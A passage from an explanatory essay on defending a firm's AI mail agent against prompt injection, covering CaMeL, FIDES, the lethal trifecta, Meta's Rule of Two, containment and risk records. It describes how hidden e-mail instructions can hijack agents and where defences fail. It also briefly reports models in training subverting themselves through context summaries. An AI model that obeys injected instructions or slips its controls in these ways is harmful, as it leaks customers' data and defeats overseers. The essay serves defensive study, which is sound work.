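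1. The planning model reads the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language: find Maria's latest e-mail, extract an address, fetch the invoice, send the invoice to the address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs the address, the quarantined model reads the e-mail and returns one. The interpreter stores it with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
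4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the firm's rules and can refuse.

If the e-mail contains a hidden instruction to collect other customers' files, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that collects them and the planning model never receives the e-mail. Unlike the rings that Zhang and colleagues added to a model's attention formula, this protection doesn't depend on how the model weighs one piece of text against another.

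The hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return a thief's address, and with the dual-model pattern alone, the invoice would go to the thief. In CaMeL, the firm can write a rule that invoices may be sent only to people allowed to read them, and the interpreter would refuse the thief's address. It would also refuse Maria's genuine new address if the firm didn't have it on file.

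CaMeL's guarantee therefore covers which actions the agent takes and, if the rules are right, where information goes. It doesn't cover whether the information is true, so a hostile e-mail can still produce a false summary. CaMeL also treats the employee's request as trustworthy, even if she has pasted in text from a website, and a mistake in the rules can leave the agent open to attack.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios, where the plan is complete before the agent meets the hostile text. They added that such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce how much an agent gets done. Ma and colleagues did test it, and their attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time. CaMeL also did the most damage to ordinary work on four of their five models. On AgentDojo without any attack, it had this effect:

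| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% |

This counts as outside confirmation, since Ma and colleagues didn't build CaMeL (though they did build ROPE, another of the ten defences they tested). But their attacker had a fixed goal and could change only the wording of its text, and CaMeL is designed to ignore such changes. Someone attacking the mail agent could instead look for a harmful action that the firm's rules permit. Testing that would mean attacking the rules, which will differ from firm to firm.

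DRIFT limits an agent to a plan but also relies on a model to judge whether incoming text conflicts with the user's task. On GPT-4o-mini, adapting the attack raised its success rate from 2.6% to 6.4%.

Assessments of CaMeL's drawbacks vary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of completed tasks "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. This forecast is plausible, since GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model and the design requires it to write a working program for every request. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, partly because programs are longer than ordinary tool requests. Moving CaMeL to a new setting also takes work. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left it out of one benchmark because its interpreter and rules are specific to each benchmark and would not carry over without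 replacing the core of the defence. The mail agent's firm would have to write and maintain its own rules.

### What FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Unlike CaMeL, which fixes the whole program at the start, FIDES lets the agent look at some results before deciding what to do next, and the software checks the labels before each action. In the tests, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent with no defence, 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off, and none against FIDES with them on.

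The result of zero successful attacks leaves out three that the benchmark had counted but that were judged, on review, to have done no real harm. The tests used only a fixed attack, and a type of data was labelled untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a firm has no list of where attacks will come from, and if it labels too little data as untrusted, the checks will let attacks through.

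These are the shares of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent. That figure compares the last two columns, where both agents face the same checks. A firm whose agent has no checks would start from the first column, and its task completion rate would fall by 16 to 46 percentage points.

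Some of this loss is intended. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are supposed to prevent, and a better model can't complete a task that the rules forbid. Other failures came from GPT-4o's confusion over variable names, and a better model helps with those. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons at greater length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. This is the best evidence that designs of this kind will lose fewer tasks as models improve.

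CaMeL and FIDES get almost the opposite results from filters on the five tests. Their weaknesses can be stated in advance: wrong rules, wrong labels and lies in permitted content. Outsiders have rarely attacked the rules themselves, and what is known about the drawbacks comes from benchmarks.

It is unclear whether any widely used agent product ran such a design by late 2026. Microsoft's researchers developed FIDES and published a tutorial for it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions it alongside the hardened system prompts and spotlighting that Microsoft uses, but that doesn't show that Microsoft runs FIDES in customers' agents. Production use would also test whether people tolerate the restrictions, which a benchmark can't. Many of Claude Code's users wrote broad exceptions to its permission prompts or switched them off. Staff whose mail agent refuses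 a third of their ordinary requests may press for looser rules, which could weaken the guarantee.

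## What to do when no mature defence exists

If the firm waits to deploy its mail agent until a defence passes all five tests, its employees will keep answering mail by hand, perhaps for years. Waiting is a way of removing the feature that creates the risk, which is one of the four classical responses to risk. The firm can also reduce the risk, transfer it or accept it.

The firm can keep the agent and give it fewer tasks. Many customers only want a copy of an invoice or a delivery date, and a web page with a login can provide both without a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends considering such alternatives for repetitive work, as well as dropping tasks of little value.

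A better model or a filter makes a successful attack less likely, but the firm can't tell by how much. Limits on what the agent can reach reduce the harm from a successful attack, and the firm can check those limits without knowing how often the model will fail.

Transfer moves some of the burden to someone else, through insurance, a contract or a provider that runs the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a provider running the agent takes on more of the work of securing the service and isolating customers from one another, while the firm still decides which data the agent may use, what authority it has and when a person must approve its actions. OpenAI sells such services and benefits from that division, but it is hard to see how a provider could make those decisions for the firm. Insurance might pay the firm's legal bills, depending on the policy, but it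 can't undo the leak of a customer's file.

The organisation accepts whatever risk remains. In the mail agent's case this is uncomfortable, because the firm accepts the risk but its customers would suffer much of the harm.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two short rules of thumb help a firm decide which features to remove. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues roughly as follows:

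1. A language model follows instructions in the text it reads, and can't reliably tell whose instructions matter.
2. The agent reads text that an attacker can write.
3. The agent can read private data.
4. The agent can send information to a place where the attacker can collect it.
5. An attacker can therefore make the agent hand over private data.

The first premise describes the model, so the firm can't change it. The next three describe the agent's design, and removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found the flaw between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. He also says an attacker can "easily" trick such an agent. That is less true of the best models of 2026, but the conclusion holds as long as some attacks succeed.

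Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta reasons that the worst attacks pass from A through B to C, so an agent that lacks one of the three can't complete the chain. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context window, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

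Willison's trifecta concerns only the theft of data. The Rule of Two also covers changes of state, such as the deletion of a customer's file by an agent following instructions in an e-mail, even if no data leaves the firm. Willison (2025) welcomed it for that reason in *New prompt injection papers*. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta permits them under supervision, while Willison tells people who combine tools from different suppliers to avoid the trifecta entirely.

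### Dropping each capability in turn

In its first design, the mail agent has all three properties and no supervision. The firm could drop any one of them:

| Dropped | New design | What the firm loses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent opens mail only from colleagues | Automatic answers to customers and suppliers | Someone takes over a colleague's mailbox |
| B | The agent answers general questions without seeing customer records | Answers about invoices and orders | A stranger gets it to promise a refund |
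| C | The agent drafts replies and an employee sends them | Much of the time it would have saved | The employee approves a harmful draft |

Meta describes a similar example, a personal assistant that reads one user's inbox. Meta drops A by having the assistant process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. That suits a personal assistant better than a firm whose enquiries mostly come from strangers.

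Dropping B means disconnecting the customer records and also cutting off access to the saved notes and the rest of the inbox, which contain private information too. The agent would have to handle each e-mail in a separate session, where it could see only that e-mail and the firm's public price list.

An agent can also change from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, an agent handling a customer's question about a late parcel could check the courier's public website, then switch off all outgoing communication, open the customer's file and leave a draft for an employee. Meta describes this kind of switch as one-way. If the agent could turn outgoing communication back on, it would be able to send out private data while a stranger's text was still in its context window.

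### Objections to counting capabilities

Many of the most useful agents need all three properties. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that people don't yet appreciate how much this restricts what agents can do. His examples of the three properties include customer records, e-mails from customers and e-mail as a way to send data out, which together nearly describe the mail agent. Meta partly agrees, and expects some sought-after uses to fit the rule badly, such as background work in which asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

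One response is to ask who the data must be kept from. David C recommends an idea from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For a verified customer, this amounts to Brauchler's trust binding plus a limit on who receives the reply. The agent would still read untrusted text, consult private records and send mail, so strictly it would still have all three capabilities. But a hidden instruction in the customer's e-mail could obtain only information that she was already entitled to see.

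This works less well when several people's text is in the same context window. As with the labels in FIDES, the agent would keep only the privileges that every sender shares, which would be almost none.

Another objection is that an agent with only two of the properties can still do plenty of harm. In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison criticised Meta's diagram for marking the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changes of state as "safe". A mail agent with no access to customer records could still send abusive replies to everyone who wrote in that morning. An agent with B and C could send the wrong customer's invoice with no attacker involved. Meta answers that the rule addresses only the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and that it supplements least privilege and doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive permissions. That is a fair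 defence, but it means a firm can't end its review on finding that an agent has only two of the properties.

The rule also depends on keeping sessions separate. The mail agent might save a note while answering strangers, then load it in a later session that has access to customer records and outgoing mail. The firm may count two properties in each session, but the later one has all three because the note is untrusted input.

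To count correctly, the firm has to save each note with its source. The internal coding agent in Meta's example similarly filters every data source by author.

Even the start of a session can be hard to identify. When a long task fills the context window, some agents replace its contents with their own summary and continue. Willison reports in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that OpenAI caught some of its models in training subverting themselves through such summaries. A window that looks fresh may therefore contain old instructions, including some the agent wrote itself.

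### Containing the damage

Containment means arranging a system so that a hijacked or mistaken model can do little harm. For this purpose, OpenAI recommends looking at an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can finish before another independent decision. In the mail agent's first design, that could be sending out the whole customer database, one reply at a time. Six mechanisms can reduce the maximum completed effect.

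**Narrow credentials**, such as the ten-minute permission to read one file, limit what data the database will return. OpenAI recommends a separate permission check at the resource itself, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors explain why that check has to happen on every request. In their invented example, a customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who compromises one component can keep using the old approvals. Neither document measures how many agent incidents narrow credentials have prevented, so the case for them rests on how access control works and on long experience with ordinary software. They also add administrative work, because somebody at the firm has to specify the permissions for each kind of task, and legitimate work stops when a permission is missing.

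**Limits on outgoing traffic** have better evidence from real products. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws on his list, usually by closing the route through which stolen data could leave. Those fixes show that the measure works against a known route, but he warns that the possible routes are almost limitless. For example, data can leave when an image loads from a website or when a user clicks a link. The mail agent's firm would therefore have to restrict the recipients of each reply and remove links and images that the model composes. Customers would notice some of these restrictions, for instance when the agent can't copy in an accountant at a new address.

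**Reversible actions** give people time to correct a mistake. The firm can cancel an order for boxes until the supplier ships it, but it can't recall an e-mail. Holding every reply for 15 minutes would be an easy precaution, although it helps only if a problem is detected in that time. The six agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of a system so that operators can return to one that worked. Restoring a database from a backup is a mature technique, but it doesn't make leaked data secret again.

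**Splitting tasks** gives different agents different powers. The agencies suggest roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict limits on what passes between them. The benchmark results for CaMeL and FIDES support the general approach, but both systems could no longer complete many ordinary tasks. More agents also mean more connections to secure, and the agencies warn in the same guidance that an error in one component can spread through the others. As with the summariser, a split helps the mail agent only if the reading agent passes on tightly limited information.

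**Logging** helps the firm notice an attack and work out what happened. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their text over several attempts, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. If the mail agent's rules allow it to search only the sender's account, a refused search for another account is unusual enough to justify an alert. The agencies warn that full logs of an agent's work can be very large and repetitive, and they advise against letting agents write to the logs. The logs would also contain customers' correspondence, so the firm would need to protect them too.

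**Stopping the agent** requires both ending its task and cancelling its credentials, according to OpenAI. Ending a task may leave its access token valid, and cancelling a credential doesn't halt work already in progress. The firm would also have to hold any queued replies and set aside recent notes. If the agent answers 1,000 e-mails a day, evenly spread, about 42 replies will go out for every hour it takes someone to react. OpenAI recommends practising the response before giving an agent broad autonomy. A drill is also the only direct evidence the firm can get that its own stop procedure works, though it takes staff time and interrupts the service. The firm needs people who can answer the mail while the agent is off.

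### An expected loss, with invented figures

To decide how much to spend on these measures, the firm might estimate its expected annual loss. Let $N$ be the number of e-mails a year, $h$ the share that are hostile, $s$ the chance that a hostile e-mail succeeds, and $c$ the cost of each success. Suppose the firm receives 365,000 e-mails, one in 100,000 is hostile, 5% of those succeed, and each success costs 200,000 dollars. All four figures are invented. Then

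$$N \cdot h \cdot s \cdot c = 365{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 0.05 \times 200{,}000 = 36{,}500$$

The expected loss is about 36,500 dollars a year. With ten times as much hostile mail, it is 365,000 dollars. The result is just as sensitive to the success rate, as these annual losses in dollars show:

| Share of mail that is hostile | 0.5% succeed | 5% succeed | 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
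| One in 1,000,000 | 365 | 3,650 | 36,500 |
| One in 100,000 | 3,650 | 36,500 | 365,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 36,500 | 365,000 | 3,650,000 |

The largest figure is 10,000 times the smallest, and the firm may have no good reason to exclude either. In the Shostack + Associates post on strategy, Shostack makes this complaint about AI risk guidance in general. He objects to instructions such as "Estimate the likelihood that an attacker will...", because readers may have no more information than the people who wrote the guidance.

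The complaint is fair if the firm reports 36,500 dollars as a finding. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing decisions. Suppose a control costs 50,000 dollars a year and would prevent the whole loss. With the other figures unchanged, it pays for itself if the firm receives at least five hostile e-mails a year. A manager may find it easier to judge whether five is plausible than to choose a value for $h$, although that threshold still depends on the invented 5%.

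Containment also reduces the cost of a successful attack, the one factor that the firm can control without knowing anything about attackers. If narrower access cuts that cost from 200,000 dollars to 2,000, every figure in the table falls a hundredfold. An average can still mislead a small firm, which might survive a loss of 36,500 dollars every year but not a single loss of several hundred thousand.

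### Injection attempts in the wild

Researchers have started to count injection attempts outside the laboratory, mostly on public web pages. In 2026 Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for familiar phrases, used its Gemini model to flag suspicious text, and then had people check the results. The early searches mainly turned up articles about prompt injection.

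Most of the genuine cases were pranks, attempts to promote a business, instructions for summarising a page or efforts to keep AI agents away. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files, but these were crude and often looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many pages that involved, so the rise could be the work of very few attackers.

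For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 version of the same archive for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches, partly by hand. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. About 81% came from the websites' own operators. Across all sources, the most common instruction was to return random numbers.

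The researchers also tested the injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials in which the models summarised web pages. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text. When the software kept the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

One page in 124,000 is close to the invented figure of one hostile e-mail in 100,000, but this is a coincidence. Most of these web pages weren't meant to steal from anyone, and a page reaches whichever agents happen to visit it, whereas an attacker can send an e-mail to a particular firm. Neither study covered private mailboxes. Both started by searching for known phrases, so they would miss a request for a customer's address worded like ordinary business correspondence. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps, which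 is a stronger claim than Google's mostly crude examples support.

These studies show the mail agent's firm that people do plant such text and that interest may be growing, but they don't provide a value for $h$. If malicious cases kept growing by 32% every three months, they would triple in a year, although two points in time are a weak basis for a forecast. The firm would still need to date any estimate of hostile mail, because the rate may change.

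### A record of what the firm accepted

Once the firm has chosen its limits, somebody has to accept what remains. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies. OpenAI similarly recommends an accountable owner for each deployment and clear triggers for reviewing it again. Neither provides a model form, but a record for the mail agent might contain these entries, with invented details:

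| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the firm accepts | A hostile e-mail may produce a false or embarrassing reply to its own sender |
| What it does not accept | One customer receiving another's file |
| Assumptions | The search returns only the verified sender's file, and replies go only to that sender |
| Evidence | The date, method and result of the last attempt to break each limit |
| Who signs | The head of customer service, with the security team's opinion attached |
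| Expiry | Six months after signing |
| What reopens it | A new model, tool or data source, a changed tool description, a new attack result, or an unexplained refused search |

The head of customer service is a sensible person to sign for the risk because her department benefits from the agent and she can switch it off. The engineers who built the agent can explain the risk, but they may not have the authority to accept it for the firm. If the possible loss exceeds her spending limit, someone more senior should sign.

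The triggers guard against the mistake AISI made when it kept relying on an old judgment about internet access. If researchers publish an attack that beats the firm's filter, for example, any assumption about the filter's success rate needs to be reviewed. The expiry date covers changes that nobody noticed.

A record can also become paperwork that mainly protects the people who signed it. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises them to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". That is reasonable legal advice, but a record can help in court without making any customer safer. If the record also lists what the company does not accept, engineers have something to test, and the signer has a reason to stop the agent when a test fails.

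### Waiting, setting limits and watching

Official and commercial advice differs on how much a firm should let an agent do while defences are immature. The six agencies are the most cautious: in May 2026 they told organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices mature. Under that advice, the mail agent could answer questions about opening hours but could not yet have access to customer files.

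The same document explains how several agents and a person should jointly approve high-stakes actions, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would never take. The agencies may mean the limit to low-risk tasks as advice for now and joint approval as preparation for later. They also recommend expanding an agent's role in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when. Yet they say that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", so it is unclear what evidence a firm should require before moving to the next stage.

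Meta and OpenAI are more willing to let agents handle sensitive data within limits. Meta's assistant may read a private inbox if it can't freely send what it finds. OpenAI would let an agent process routine invoices but stop it from renewing a subscription, even if the payment were small enough to be allowed, because its task didn't include signing contracts. Both companies want people to use agents, so they have a reason to prefer limits to waiting. OpenAI also argues that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards unsupervised tools. This is a real drawback of waiting, although OpenAI's guide gives no figures for how often it happens.

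Other advice puts more weight on watching the agent. A July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists live monitoring, alerts, logs and ways to interrupt an agent, though it also refers readers to the stricter joint guidance. Anthropic went further by making automated checking the default in its coding agent on several plans. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, takes this as a sign that the company is "really confident" in the system. Meta is studying whether oversight agents could eventually provide the supervision that its rule requires.

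Monitoring is weakest where a single action does the harm. If the mail agent sends a customer's file to a stranger, an alert a minute later can only limit further losses. Somebody also has to respond to the alert, and Shostack says businesses are not going to fund regular review of a model's output. OpenAI warns in its guide that advisory checks should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

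The right choice depends mainly on the harm a mistake could cause. A mail agent that can open only the sender's file and reply only to the sender can reasonably be deployed within limits, since its worst ordinary failure is a bad answer. If an employee's agent can search every customer's file, it should save its replies as drafts instead of sending them. A firm that can't enforce either restriction has good reason to wait, even if it can monitor the agent.

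### What a quiet year proves

A firm that deploys within limits may have no incidents for a year and conclude that it can relax them. With the invented figures above, the expected number of successful attacks is $N \cdot h \cdot s = 0.1825$ a year. If attacks arrive independently, the chance of a year without a success is approximately

$$e^{-0.1825} \approx 0.83$$

The firm would have an 83% chance of a quiet year even though its expected loss was $36,500. With ten times as much hostile mail the chance would be 16%, and with a tenth as much it would be 98%. A quiet year is some evidence against the highest of these rates, but it does little to distinguish between the other two. The evidence is weaker still if the firm might not notice a disclosure, or if attackers haven't tried yet.

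David C says this happened with SQL injection. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. He fears that firms will repeat the pattern by building language models into most of their applications before attackers take much interest.

People who supervise an agent can also become less careful when nothing goes wrong. Testers in Anthropic's approval study refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and managers could become less careful in the same way over months.

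The firm can get better evidence by attacking its own agent. Once a month, an employee could send the agent an e-mail asking for an invented customer's file, varying the wording each time. If the agent discloses the file, the firm should switch the agent off and reopen the record. If nothing happens and the log contains no refused search, the model may have ignored the request or the logging may have failed, and somebody needs to find out which.
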